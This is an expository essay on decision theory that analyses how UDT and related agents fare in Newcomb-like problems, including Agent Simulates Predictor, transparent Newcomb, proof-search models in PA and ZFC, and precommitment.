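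This helps in the choice between $5 and $10. Suppose the agent finds a misleading proof that taking the $10 pays nothing. That proof has to quote the world program, so *L* is probably at least as large as the program. A search up to length 10<sup>*L*</sup> is then long enough to find the genuine proof that taking the $10 pays $10. Together, the two proofs imply that the agent doesn't take the $10, and when the agent finds this, it takes the $10. But a system that proves only true statements can't have proved that the agent wouldn't take the $10, so the agent could not have found the misleading proof. The need to quote the world program therefore protects the agent here, although it defeats the agent when *N* is random.

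This protection requires the agent to check about 2^(10^*L*) strings if the proofs are in binary. Even when *L* is only 1,000, the exponent has 1,001 digits, which is why the agent needs such a large *N*. The *N* defined above is large enough as long as *L* is below about ten billion bits, which is ample for a proof about a short program. In that case the agent one-boxes long before the deadline and gets $1,000,000.

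In the comments on *A model of UDT without proof limits*, one reader suggested extending the search only to length *L* + 1. Another agreed that this should work in practice and said that the longer search mainly makes the agent's behaviour easier to prove. Such an agent would succeed at much smaller values of *N*, but it would still have to try about 2<sup>*L*</sup> strings, so it would fail at a random *N* as before.

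Slepnev's third result therefore covers only a tiny minority of values of *N*, those whose definitions are extraordinarily short for their size. It also assumes that the intended proof exists and is not too long compared with *N*. The original agent, on which this one is based, fails in any problem where the misleading proofs are exponentially shorter than the genuine ones. *A model of UDT without proof limits* suggests that someone could probably construct such a problem, but doesn't give an example.

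### Running time as something an agent chooses

Theorists designed UDT for problems in which the payoff depends only on the agent's decision. A UDT agent evaluates each answer by supposing that it will return it, and makes that supposition true for the answer it has found to be best by returning it. Slepnev's wider point is that a program can treat other facts about itself in the same way. It can work out the payoff for each combination of answer and running time, choose the best combination, and make both suppositions true by returning that answer at that time.

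To do this, a program only needs to keep an accurate count of the steps it has taken, including those it spends on counting. Slepnev compares this to writing a program that prints its own source code, a well-known programming exercise. A sufficiently clever program could decide to waste time, stop after an even number of steps, or use a certain amount of memory.

However, it has less freedom over its running time than over its answer, because it can always decide to run longer but can't decide to have finished already. If an agent discovers after *N* steps that it should have stopped sooner, it is too late to do so. The third agent avoids this problem only because *N* is so large that its whole search fits inside the deadline.

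The limited predictor problem is also simpler than many problems of this kind, because answering quickly never hurts the agent. Slepnev calls a problem "LPP-like" if the payoff depends only on the agent's answer and its running time, and returning the same answer sooner never lowers the payoff. The limited predictor problem qualifies because, as the payoff table shows, finishing early raises the payoff of one-boxing from nothing to $1,000,000 and leaves the payoff of two-boxing at $1,000. The ordinary Newcomb's problem also qualifies, since running time makes no difference there, and Slepnev's third agent handles it as well.

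An agent facing a problem in this class never has a reason to delay once it knows what to return. Outside this class, it might. For example, if a predictor filled the box only for agents that deliberated for at least a thousand steps, an agent that worked out the answer in a hundred would have to wait before returning it. Slepnev's third agent has no provision for waiting, but a program that chose its running time more freely could do it.

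FDT is easier to apply to agents that deliberate slowly if the output of a decision procedure includes the time at which it returns an answer. Then "one-box within *N* steps" and "one-box later" are different outputs, and FDT can prefer the first. Whether a problem can fairly distinguish between them is a separate question. Even this broader notion of output is too narrow for some predictors. A predictor that relies on proof may be able to foresee one agent's choice but not another's, even if both return the same answer after the same number of steps. This matters most when the agent can simulate the predictor.

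## What goes wrong when the agent can simulate the predictor?

In Agent Simulates Predictor (ASP), a version of Newcomb's problem that Gary Drescher proposed, the agent has enough computing power to run the predictor's entire program and learn the prediction before it chooses. The predictor cannot simulate the agent, so it relies on a general understanding of the agent's decision theory, in this case UDT, and computing power. Since only one of them simulates the other, they don't get caught in a loop as Marion and her predictor did.

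Drescher's argument goes as follows:

1. The agent simulates the predictor and learns what the prediction is.
2. It now gives that prediction a probability of 1. The probability stays at 1 whichever act the agent supposes it will take.
3. The contents of the opaque box are therefore the same in both of the agent's calculations, and two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead.
4. The predictor cannot reproduce the simulation, but it can follow steps 1 to 3 in outline, because they hold whichever prediction it makes. It concludes that the agent will two-box.
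5. The predictor leaves the opaque box empty. The agent's simulation correctly shows this, and the agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

A weaker UDT agent that cannot simulate the predictor, and knows only that the predictor is reliable, expects the prediction to match its choice, so it one-boxes. The predictor can predict this too, and the agent gets $1,000,000. The stronger agent's extra computing power costs it $999,000, even though both the prediction and its simulation are correct.

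Drescher concludes that the agent would be better off with a different decision theory that one-boxes here, provided the predictor can tell that it will. If the agent one-boxed for reasons the predictor couldn't follow, it might find the box empty and get nothing.

Switching to EDT would not help, because an EDT agent two-boxes once it has calculated the prediction, just as it does when it is certain of a default. A CDT agent two-boxes with or without the simulation.

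### Why an updateless agent uses the result

UDT's failure here is surprising because it does well in a problem that looks almost the same. When both boxes are transparent, a UDT agent leaves the $1,000 behind even though it can see the million. In ASP, the agent in effect looks into the opaque box by calculating what the predictor put there, so one might expect it to leave the $1,000 again.

The difference is that UDT sets aside only what the agent observes. The agent compares policies as if it had not yet received any input, but it uses all the reasoning it can do to work out the consequences of each policy. That reasoning includes simulating the predictor, and the agent treats the result as a mathematical fact that stays fixed under every policy.

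The same weakness appears in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) uses a version in which both players get $2 if they cooperate and $1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets $3 and the other player gets nothing. If two similar UDT programs play and the second watches the first move, both can still cooperate, because the second chooses its policy as if it hadn't looked. But if the second player can also calculate the first player's move, that move becomes a known fact, and defecting pays $1 more whatever the move is. The first player expects this and defects too, so they get $1 each instead of $2.

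The obvious advice for the agent in ASP is not to run the simulation. A person could follow this advice, and the predictor might well foresee that she would. It is harder to find a general decision theory that gives this advice when it is needed, and the versions of UDT formalised by then gave the agent no way to stop calculating. The agent could even run the simulation, provided it reliably ignored the result, because the predictor could then foresee one-boxing and fill the box. Later proposals try to achieve something like this by having the agent settle its policy before the long calculation, which is a form of precommitment.

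Some participants in the early discussions of ASP denied that the agent makes a mistake. They said the predictor might as well be a rock with "two-box" written on it. Nobody would criticise an agent for taking both boxes if a rock had determined their contents.

But the predictor reached its answer by reasoning about this agent, and would have reached a different answer about an agent that ignored the simulation. The defenders of two-boxing replied that this compares two agents facing different problems, when the question is what one agent should do in the problem it faces. The reply is reasonable for an agent that is already running and cannot change how it reasons. It is much weaker for a programmer deciding what kind of agent to build, because her decision affects what the predictor will conclude.

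### A formal version

Drescher's argument leaves unclear how a weak predictor can be sure what a much stronger agent will do. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor*, which LessWrong's *Agent Simulates Predictor* page credits to the user orthonormal, answers this with a formal model related to an earlier one by Slepnev. The agent and the predictor both search for proofs, like the agents in the limited predictor problem, but differ in how far they search and which axioms they use.

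One set of axioms is Peano arithmetic (PA), which covers the whole numbers. The other is ZFC, the standard axioms for set theory, from which mathematicians can derive nearly all of ordinary mathematics. ZFC is stronger than PA and proves that PA is sound, meaning that whatever PA proves about the whole numbers is true. PA cannot prove even its own consistency, let alone that of ZFC.

The predictor looks for a proof that the agent one-boxes or a proof that it two-boxes. It fills the opaque box if it proves that the agent one-boxes and leaves it empty if it proves that the agent two-boxes. If it finds neither proof, it leaves the box empty by default.

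The agent first looks for a proof that one of its acts pays $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0. As soon as it finds such a proof, it takes that act. If it finds none, it two-boxes.

The model has two versions, which differ only in who uses which system:

| | Predictor searches | Agent searches | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent has stronger axioms | all proofs in PA | proofs in ZFC up to length *N* | Agent one-boxes and gets $1,000,000 |
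| Agent has a longer search | proofs in ZFC up to length *N* | all proofs in PA | Agent two-boxes and gets $1,000 |

Searching all proofs takes a halting oracle.

Both results depend on one lemma. Suppose a program always answers either "one-box" or "two-box", and ZFC has a short proof that the program stops within some number of steps. Then ZFC also has a short proof of this statement: the program answers "one-box" if and only if PA proves that it does.

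ZFC proves the two halves of this statement in different ways. If PA proves that the program answers "one-box", then it does, because PA is sound, which ZFC can prove. Conversely, if the program answers "one-box", PA has a proof of this that lists every step of the run. That proof may be astronomically long, but ZFC only has to prove that it exists, which takes roughly as many symbols as writing down the limit on the number of steps.

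### When the agent has stronger axioms

An agent that searches ZFC up to length *N* checks only finitely many proofs, so it always stops. The search may take a vast number of steps, but a short formula gives an upper limit, so the lemma applies. ZFC therefore has a short proof that the agent one-boxes if and only if PA proves that it does. If *N* is large enough, the agent can use this proof in its own search and rely on the predictor to be right without knowing the prediction.

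The agent first looks for a proof that some act pays $1,001,000. Suppose it found one for two-boxing. It would two-box immediately, PA would prove that it did, and the predictor would leave the opaque box empty, so the payoff would be only $1,000. ZFC can verify each of these steps, so it would prove that the agent two-boxes and that the payoff is both $1,001,000 and $1,000. If ZFC is consistent, there is no such proof.

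The same reasoning rules out a proof that one-boxing pays $1,001,000, because the agent would act on it and get $1,000,000. It also rules out a proof that two-boxing pays $1,000,000.

But there is a proof that one-boxing pays $1,000,000. If the agent one-boxes, then by the lemma PA proves that it one-boxes. The predictor then finds that proof and fills the box. This argument is short enough for the agent to find, so the agent one-boxes.

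The predictor still has to discover for itself that the agent takes one box. The agent's run is finite, so PA has a proof of this that writes out the run step by step. A predictor that can search all proofs in PA will find it.

### When the agent has a longer search

In the other version, the agent can search all proofs in PA, and the predictor searches ZFC only up to length *N*. The predictor's program is now certain to stop within a known limit, so PA can prove what it does by writing out its steps. The agent's unlimited search will find that proof, which is the formal equivalent of simulating the predictor.

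The predictor can reason in ZFC about both of the answers it might give:

- **It predicts one-boxing.** PA then proves that the opaque box is full, and so that two-boxing pays $1,001,000. The agent looks for this payoff first. It cannot find a proof that one-boxing pays as much, because it would act on that proof and get only $1,000,000, and PA would have proved something false. So the agent two-boxes.
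- **It predicts two-boxing.** PA then proves that the opaque box is empty. The agent finds no proof that any act pays $1,001,000 or $1,000,000, since it would act on such a proof and receive less. When it gets down to $1,000, it finds a proof that two-boxing pays that amount, and it two-boxes.

The agent two-boxes either way. ZFC has a short proof of this, because the proof only has to establish that the long proofs in PA exist and that PA proves nothing false. For a large enough *N*, the predictor finds this proof, predicts two-boxing and leaves the box empty. The agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

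A slow agent in the limited predictor problem can also end up with $1,000, but only because of the predictor's default, so changing that default to "one-box" would help. Here the predictor has a proof that the agent two-boxes and never needs its default, so the same change would affect neither the proof nor the agent's payoff.

The model also shows that more power does not always hurt an agent. Stronger axioms help the agent, because with them it can prove that the prediction will match its choice without proving what the prediction is. It does worse with a longer search, which lets it establish what is in the box separately from its choice.

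*Agent Simulates Predictor using Second Level Oracles* notes that this result also has a version in which both searches are limited and one is much longer than the other, and works out another, based on an idea of Jessica Taylor's, in which neither search has a length limit. In the unlimited version, one side has a halting oracle for ZFC, and the other has a more powerful oracle for PA+Π<sub>1</sub>. This system adds to PA, as axioms, all true statements of the form "every whole number has property *F*", where a finite calculation can check *F* for any given number. The consistency of PA is one of these axioms, since it amounts to the claim that no whole number encodes a proof of a contradiction in PA.

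The lemma also holds here. If a statement of this form is true, it is already an axiom of PA+Π<sub>1</sub>. If it is false, some number is a counterexample, and PA can disprove the statement by calculation. So PA+Π<sub>1</sub> correctly proves or disproves every such statement, and ZFC can prove that it does. As before, the agent one-boxes if it is the one using ZFC and two-boxes if it is the one with the more powerful oracle.

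### Is the agent right not to trust the predictor?

A commenter on the formal model raised a possible defence of the agent that two-boxes. The agent reasons in PA, which cannot prove that ZFC is consistent, so it cannot rule out that the predictor's axioms, those of ZFC, are contradictory. Anything follows from contradictory axioms, so the predictor might "prove" that the agent two-boxes whatever the agent actually did. Its prediction would then depend on the agent's choice no more than a default does, and two-boxing is correct when the agent knows that a default applies.

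The same commenter still found the agent's reasoning worrying. The agent's system proves "if I one-box, the payoff is $0" but does not prove "if I one-box, the payoff is $1,000,000". Both statements are true in formal logic because the agent doesn't one-box. If the system proved both, that would at least show that neither is informative about what one-boxing would really bring. If it proved neither, the agent would have no answer about what one-boxing pays. Because it proves only the $0 statement, the agent has no sign that anything is wrong.

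Giving the agent more trust in the predictor doesn't solve the problem. For example, the problem remains if we add an axiom to the agent's system that everything ZFC proves about programs is true, and leave the predictor unchanged.

If the predictor found a proof that the agent two-boxes, the agent would discover this and conclude that it doesn't one-box. It could then prove "if I one-box, I get $1,001,000", because the "if" part would be false. It would act on that proof and one-box, so the predictor's proof would be wrong. If the predictor instead found a proof that the agent one-boxes, the agent would learn that the box was full and take both, so that proof would be wrong too. Assuming that ZFC proves only truths, the predictor can therefore find neither proof, and the agent's extra trust has only made it unpredictable. The predictor falls back on its default and leaves the box empty.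 The agent works this out, two-boxes and again gets $1,000.

So the lack of trust explains less than the commenter's defence suggests. The deeper problem is that the agent uses logical implication to judge what would happen if it chose differently. Soares and Fallenstein doubt that this is the right method in general, and they give a simpler case where it fails. In their example, a program always returns "low" in a world that pays $3 for "high", $2 for "medium" and $1 for "low". PA proves that the program doesn't return "medium", so it also proves that if the program returns "medium", it gets $3. An observer who searches for proofs as these agents do may therefore conclude that "medium" would have been the program's best answer.

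A UDT agent that evaluates its own options avoids this particular error, because acting on such a proof would make it false. In ASP, however, the agent's conclusion about one-boxing rests on a sound proof that the box is empty. To see the advantage of one-boxing, the agent would have to suppose that a different choice goes with a different prediction, even though it has already calculated the prediction. Soares and Fallenstein say that no satisfactory theory of such suppositions yet exists.

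### A bargaining game with the same problem

In Newcomb's problem the predictor has no stake in the outcome. When both sides have a stake, the weaker one can exploit the stronger one's ability to predict. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with a game between a human and a UDT agent that can fully simulate her. Each player writes down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets their own number in dollars. Otherwise neither gets anything.

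The human doesn't know exactly how UDT works, but she has heard that it is a very powerful predictor. She decides to write 9, expecting the agent to foresee this and adapt. The agent simulates her and sees that she will write 9. If it writes 0, it gets nothing, and if it writes 2 or more, the total is above 10 and it also gets nothing. So it writes 1 and gets $1, and she gets $9.

Nine is the most she can demand while leaving the agent something to gain by giving way. If she wrote 10, the agent would get nothing whatever it wrote, so it would have no particular reason to choose the 0 she needs. Two equally powerful players would presumably settle on $5 each.

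The human is in much the same position as Drescher's predictor. She can't simulate the agent, but she knows that it will calculate her move, treat it as fixed and choose the best response. Soares and Fallenstein compare her position to a "first mover advantage" and find it unsatisfactory that greater predictive power can harm an agent.

They credit the game to a 2011 work by Slepnev. Wei Dai disputed this in an answer to *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem*. He said he could not find the game in that work and that, as far as he knew, he was the first to present it as a problem for UDT. Slepnev did include a version of it, "the stupid winner paradox", in a list of open problems, without saying who devised it. Dai also believes that Drescher arrived at ASP by simplifying the bargaining game, much as Newcomb's problem simplifies the Prisoner's Dilemma.

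The agent would do better against this human if she knew that it would not adapt to her number. Her best response would be 5 if it always wrote 5, and 1 if it always wrote 9, in which case the agent would collect $9. But refusing to adapt helps only if the other player gives way, and two players who both insist on 9 get nothing.

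## What if no prediction would come true, or more than one would?

An agent who can simulate her predictor knows what is in the opaque box before she chooses. If the box were transparent, she would know this without any computation. Transparent boxes also show that when an agent can react to the prediction, there may be no prediction that would come true, or there may be two, however fast or skilled the predictor is.

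Suppose that both boxes are transparent, and call the one that may hold $1,000,000 the large box. The original rule seems to carry over, so that the large box is full if and only if the agent will in fact take it alone. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) cites papers by the philosophers Frank Arntzenius and David Gauthier that state the problem this way.

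Because the agent sees whether the large box is full or empty, her policy must specify a choice for each case. *Thoughts on the Transparent Newcomb's Problem* names the four possible policies. A one-boxer always takes only the large box, and a two-boxer always takes both. A conformist one-boxes if the large box is full and two-boxes if it is empty, and a rebel does the reverse.

We can find which contents satisfy the rule for a given policy by assuming that the box is full, working out what the agent does, and checking whether the million should be there under the rule. We then do the same for an empty box. A two-boxer who sees a full box takes both boxes, so under the rule the full box should have been empty. She also takes both if she sees an empty box, which satisfies the rule, so only an empty box is consistent with her policy.

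| Policy | On seeing it full | On seeing it empty | Contents consistent with the rule | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxer | one-boxes | one-boxes | full | $1,000,000 |
| Two-boxer | two-boxes | two-boxes | empty | $1,000 |
| Conformist | one-boxes | two-boxes | full or empty | $1,000,000 or $1,000 |
| Rebel | two-boxes | one-boxes | neither | undetermined |

The rebel is a diagonalising agent who can read the prediction instead of computing it. The conformist is a new case, because even a predictor with perfect knowledge of her policy and unlimited time couldn't work out from the rule what to put in the box.

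### The missing default

The problem is therefore incomplete until someone says what the predictor does with conformists and rebels. Suppose it uses the same default for both:

| Policy | Default "empty" | Default "full" |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxer | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Two-boxer | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Conformist | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Rebel | $0 | $1,001,000 |

The rebel's policy is the worst of the four under one default and the best under the other. *Thoughts on the Transparent Newcomb's Problem* finds "empty" the more natural default. Under that default, the predictor fills the box only for agents who would one-box whatever they saw. The paper also suggests a configuration with both boxes empty, which would leave a conformist or rebel who faced it with nothing.

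Whatever the predictor predicts, a conformist will make it true and a rebel will make it false. Choosing the prediction at random doesn't help with a rebel, because she sees the result before she acts.

Claiming less for the predictor, for example that it is right in 99% of cases, does not avoid the difficulty. MacDermott and colleagues point out that a rebel falsifies this claim too, since the predictor is wrong about her in every case. They mention a remedy by the philosopher C. J. G. Meacham, who stipulates that agents may not follow policies like the rebel's. This excludes the rebel, for whom no prediction comes true, but leaves the conformist, for whom two do, so the problem would still need a default.

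### Predicting the response to a full box

The more common remedy is Drescher's own rule, under which the predictor fills the large box if and only if it expects the agent to take only that box *on seeing it full*. Her response to an empty box then no longer matters. The payoffs below are for a predictor that never errs and for one that is right 99% of the time about her response to a full box, whichever response she would give.

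| Policy | Perfect predictor | 99% accurate predictor (expected payoff) |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxer | $1,000,000 | $990,000 |
| Two-boxer | $1,000 | $11,000 |
| Conformist | $1,000,000 | $990,010 |
| Rebel | $0 | $10,010 |

Every policy now has a definite payoff. The predictor correctly predicts that the rebel would take both boxes if she saw the large one full, so it leaves that box empty. She then takes the empty box alone, but this doesn't refute the prediction, which was only about what she would do if the box were full. For the conformist, leaving the large box empty would now be a mistake, even though she would then take both boxes.

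The conformist and the one-boxer do equally well with a perfect predictor. If the predictor wrongly leaves the large box empty 1% of the time, the conformist gets $10 more on average, because she takes the visible $1,000 in those cases. MacDermott and colleagues get the same average, $990,010, for an agent who has committed to one-boxing if the large box is full but is free to take the $1,000 otherwise. In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020), agents also take the $1,000 when they find the large box empty, since the prediction doesn't depend on that choice.

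To explain why the remedy works, MacDermott and colleagues draw each problem as a graph, with arrows from each fact to whatever depends on it. Under the original rule, the contents depend on the agent's choice. But she looks before she chooses, so her choice also depends on the contents, and the arrows form a loop. If the prediction depends on her policy instead, the loop disappears. Her policy influences the contents, and the policy and the contents together determine her choice. MacDermott and colleagues recommend stating all such problems this way and treat a prediction of her response to one particular observation as a special case.

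However, someone still has to decide which observation the predictor asks about. The predictor could just as well fill the large box if and only if the agent would take it alone on seeing it *empty*. With a perfect predictor, the one-boxer would still get $1,000,000 and the two-boxer $1,000, but the conformist would get only $1,000. The rebel would find the box full, take both and leave with $1,001,000. This problem is as well defined as Drescher's, but the rebel earns the most in it instead of the least.

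### Agent Simulates Predictor as a game for one player

The same gaps appear in ASP if we treat the result of the agent's simulation as something it sees. *Single player extensive-form games as a model of UDT* (Slepnev, posting as cousin_it, 2014) models updateless choice as a game with one player. The game is a tree in which either chance or the player picks the branch at each branching point, and every path ends in a payoff. If the player can't tell certain points apart, it must follow the same rule at all of them. The solution is the strategy with the highest expected payoff over the whole tree.

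Slepnev thought that ASP could not fit this model, because the agent is uncertain about the result of a calculation, not about an event it has yet to observe. A commenter on the post drew a tree for it anyway. The agent has to plan for two situations, one where its simulation shows a prediction of one-boxing and one where it shows a prediction of two-boxing. This gives the same four policies as transparent boxes. The predictor expects one-boxing from a one-boxer and two-boxing from a two-boxer, but ASP as usually stated doesn't specify what it expects from the others. The commenter therefore assumed that the predictor expects one-boxing from a conformist with probability *x* and from a rebel with probability *y*, and left both values free.

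| Policy | Expected payoff | *x* = *y* = 0 | *x* = 1, *y* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxer | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Two-boxer | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Conformist | $1,000 + $999,000*x* | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Rebel | $1,001,000*y* | $0 | $0 |

The commenter guessed that *x* = *y* = 0 is the default reading of ASP, which makes always one-boxing the only best policy. The conformist can at best tie with the one-boxer, when *x* = 1. The rebel beats the one-boxer only if 1,001,000*y* > 1,000,000, which requires *y* to be greater than 1000/1001, or about 0.999. Always one-boxing is therefore a best policy for almost any values of *x* and *y*.

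The two probabilities also cover the earlier rules for transparent boxes. A default of "empty" corresponds to *x* = *y* = 0 and a default of "full" to *x* = *y* = 1. Drescher's rule corresponds to *x* = 1 and *y* = 0, and the rule based on the agent's response to an empty box corresponds to *x* = 0 and *y* = 1. The tree leaves out agents who randomise because, as the commenter noted, the predictor might respond to them in some special way.

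One-boxing is clearly best in the tree, yet a UDT agent two-boxes in ASP. The tree assumes that the agent settles its response to each prediction before it learns which one the predictor made, but a UDT agent settles only its responses to observations in advance. The tree also assumes that the predictor can recognise an unconditional one-boxer, and Slepnev doubted that every predictor could work out every truth about the agent.

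He replied that logical uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about what a calculation will show, needs to be tackled directly, not hidden in a diagram that leaves it unspecified. The commenter agreed that a theory is needed to explain why the tree should look like this. The tree shows which policy does best, but it doesn't explain how an agent that reasons like UDT could come to adopt it.

Filling the gaps in ASP doesn't change the agent's reasoning either. The commenter proposed that the predictor search only for a proof, up to some maximum length, that the agent one-boxes, and fill the box if and only if it finds one. Slepnev expected a UDT agent to still two-box, for the same reason as before. The formal model of ASP supports his view, since its predictor already fills the box only if it finds such a proof.

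### Predictions about a box that is never full

If the predictor is perfect and follows Drescher's rule, a two-boxer will never see the large box full. The predictor fills the box only if she would take one box on seeing it full, and she would take both. Assuming that she sees it full therefore leads to a contradiction. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the assumption implies both that she would take one box and that she would take two.

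EDT has a related problem. The expected value of two-boxing, given a full box, is an average over the cases in which the agent sees a full box and takes both. With a perfect predictor, those cases have probability zero, so the usual formula for a conditional probability would require dividing by zero.

Chris Leong's *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors* examines this question using Parfit's Hitchhiker, a problem with the same structure. A traveller is stranded in the desert, and a driver will take her to town only if he predicts that she will pay him once they arrive. If his predictions are always right, a traveller who would refuse to pay never reaches town, so it is unclear what he is predicting about her.

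One answer is to allow the predictor a very small chance of error. Leong imagines drawing a random number from 1 to 10,000. If the number is 1, the driver gives the traveller a lift regardless, and otherwise the driver predicts perfectly. Even if the number is 120, we can easily imagine that it had been 1, in which case a traveller who never pays would be in town and would refuse to pay. The 99% accurate predictor avoids the contradiction in the same way, because it sometimes fills the box for a two-boxer.

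Leong objects that an agent may want to act differently towards a perfect predictor than towards one with even a tiny error rate, so we can't infer her response to the perfect predictor from her response to the imperfect one. *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism*, which applies a newer decision theory to these puzzles, also treats the transparent problem and a slightly noisy version separately.

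The driver could instead pick this traveller up only if it is logically coherent for her to be in town. Leong finds it unclear what this would mean concretely. A commitment not to pay in an impossible situation hardly seems to commit her to anything. Since everything follows from a contradiction, all impossible situations are logically equivalent, so refusing to pay in town would be no different from refusing to pay on the moon.

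His own answer separates a situation from the input that represents it. For a two-boxer and a full box, it works as follows:

1. Find an agent who could consistently see a full box, such as a one-boxer.
2. Record what that agent would observe, including the statement of the problem.
3. Give the same observations to the two-boxer's program as its input.
4. Count whatever the program returns as what she would do on seeing a full box.

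This involves no contradiction, because a program can respond to an input that misdescribes its circumstances. The two-boxer may conclude from her model of the world that the input is impossible, but the model could be wrong, and her program still has to do something. Leong later noticed that UDT already works in much this way. Alignment Forum's *Perfect Predictor* makes the same point, that the mapping UDT chooses can include inputs the agent will never receive.

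A predictor that simulates the agent can carry out this procedure literally, by showing a copy of her a simulated full box. This also helps explain why the agent still has a decision to make. If she knew for certain that she was the real agent, looking at a real box filled by a perfect predictor, she could infer that she would take only that box. Her choice is open only if she can't tell whether the full box is real or one that the predictor is showing to a copy.

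I think Leong's answer is the most workable of the three for programs, but it makes the prediction depend on details that the story usually leaves out.

As Leong acknowledges, different observations can correspond to the same situation, and an agent might respond differently to seeing the banknotes than to reading a label that lists them. The predictor then has to know exactly what the agent would observe. A program might also treat an apparently impossible input as an error and return nothing, in which case the predictor would still need a default.

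## When does precommitment help?

An agent who expects to meet a predictor often does better if something fixes her choice before the predictor examines her. People use "precommitment" for binding oneself to a later act, for deciding early in one's own deliberation, and for following a good policy without having taken any step to adopt it. Decision theorists agree about the value of binding but disagree about the other two.

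### Binding, deciding early and following a policy

Suppose a CDT agent can sign a contract before the forecast that fines her $2,000 for two-boxing. Once she has signed, two-boxing pays $1,000 less than one-boxing, so she will one-box, and a perfect predictor will fill the opaque box. She gets $1,000,000 instead of $1,000, so she should be willing to pay up to $999,000 for the contract. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, she should still pay up to $979,000, the difference between the expected payoffs of one-boxing and two-boxing.

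CDT recommends signing before the prediction because her signature helps cause the predictor to fill the opaque box. After the prediction, the same contract is worthless to her, since the contents are settled and the fine can only cost her money. If she had already signed, she would then pay up to $1,000 to get out. A contract with a $500 exit fee is therefore useless. The predictor would foresee that she would pay the fee and take both boxes to come out $500 ahead, so it would leave the opaque box empty.

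Almost everyone agrees that an agent who can commit herself before the predictor acts should do so. But in Newcomb's problem she has no way to commit, and she arrives after the predictor has acted. Under CDT, she should take both boxes and regret that she never had the chance to commit. On one view, this is an ordinary conflict between earlier and later preferences, like planning to eat half a cookie and then eating all of it. UDT and FDT agents don't have this conflict, because they act as if they had already made every commitment that would have been worth making, whether or not they had the chance.

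A causal decision theorist can object that this assumes a commitment nobody made. Saying "I precommit" binds no one, and an agent who is still free to take both boxes gains $1,000 by taking them. Defenders of FDT reply that the predictor examined the agent's way of choosing, which existed before she arrived even if she never committed herself. The strength of this reply depends on how the predictor works. If it simulated her, the copy went through the same deliberation, including any last-minute switch to one-boxing. If it relied on her past record, a last-minute switch comes too late to affect the prediction.

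An agent can also settle her choice early, while the predictor can still follow her reasoning, and then go on thinking about other things. If the predictor is watching her deliberate, deciding early helps cause the forecast, so CDT can recommend it. But if the predictor ran a copy of her yesterday, her decision has no causal effect on what is in the box, and only a theory like FDT gives her a reason to decide early.

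### What a commitment needs

A commitment helps only if the agent makes it early enough and the predictor can both see it and tell that it will hold. A program that decides early may meet only some of these conditions.

Suppose an agent's program runs for a billion steps. At step 1,000 it writes "one-box" to a memory slot called `choice`. It then does other calculations until its last step, which returns whatever `choice` contains. The predictor can simulate only a million steps.

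If the predictor waits for the agent's answer, as in the limited predictor problem, the commitment does not change the prediction. The agent is still running after a million steps, so the predictor applies its default and leaves the opaque box empty. The agent then takes only that box and gets nothing, $1,000 less than if it had never committed.

A predictor that can reason from the partial run does not have to use its default. It finds that `choice` contains "one-box" and reads the rest of the program. If no later instruction changes `choice`, and a counter guarantees that the program stops, the predictor can give a short proof that the agent will one-box. It can then fill the box without simulating the remaining 999 million steps.

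The predictor has to read the rest of the program because another agent might behave identically for the first million steps and then change `choice` to "two-box" at step 900 million. The table gives each agent's payoff against three predictors that all leave the box empty by default.

| Predictor | Agent that keeps its commitment | Agent that switches later |
|---|---|---|
| Waits for the final answer | $0 | $1,000 |
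| Takes any commitment at face value | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Checks that the commitment will hold | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

An agent gains by keeping its commitment only if the predictor checks whether it will. If the predictor accepts commitments without checking, every agent has a reason to break its own.

The timing of the precommitment also matters. If the agent writes "one-box" only at step two million, after the simulation has ended, the predictor has to prove from the program alone what the agent will decide.

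An agent that isn't sure whether the predictor can verify its commitment should usually commit anyway, since one-boxing is again worthwhile if the probability that the predictor can verify it is above 0.001.

### Repairs for Agent Simulates Predictor

In ASP, the agent computes the prediction before it chooses and then treats the prediction as fixed. Most proposed fixes make the agent decide how to respond before it knows the prediction.

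Abram Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, does this with a logical inductor, an algorithm that gives probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them the longer it runs. It works like a betting market in which simple programs trade on whether each statement is true and the prices serve as probabilities. Demski's agent first runs the inductor briefly and uses the resulting probabilities to choose a policy. The policy specifies how the agent will act on the better probabilities it gets from a much longer run.

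The predictor in this version of ASP also uses a logical inductor. It runs the inductor for longer than the agent needs to choose a policy, but stops long before the agent does. In the earlier example, the agent would choose its policy at step 1,000, the predictor would stop at a million, and the agent would continue to a billion. At step 1,000 the agent can't yet tell what the prediction will be, so it expects the prediction to depend on its policy and chooses to one-box. The predictor fills the box because it can reproduce that stage of the agent's reasoning.

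The best policy depends on the predictor's rule. If the predictor fills the box whenever it considers one-boxing at least 95% likely, the agent should one-box with a probability just above 95%. It then always finds the box full and takes the extra $1,000 almost 5% of the time, averaging nearly $1,000,050. If the amount in the box is proportional to the predicted probability of one-boxing, the agent should one-box every time.

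A commenter on *Predictable Exploration*, an earlier post about the same two-stage method, explains why the method doesn't transfer easily to agents that search for proofs. Suppose the predictor uses stronger axioms than the agent but has less time. An agent that stopped very early could reason that if it one-boxed, the predictor could find a short proof of this, so the agent would get $1,000,000. It would find no proof of a higher payoff, so it would one-box.

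But the agent also needs to work out for itself that this is the moment to stop. It must stop early enough to prove that the predictor could foresee its choice, but late enough to have checked that the predictor makes no false predictions in the time it has. Without that check, the agent can't rule out getting the money from both boxes. The commenter thinks both conditions are very unlikely to hold at once, because of a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. A logical inductor avoids this difficulty because it can learn to trust a stronger proof system without proving that system sound.

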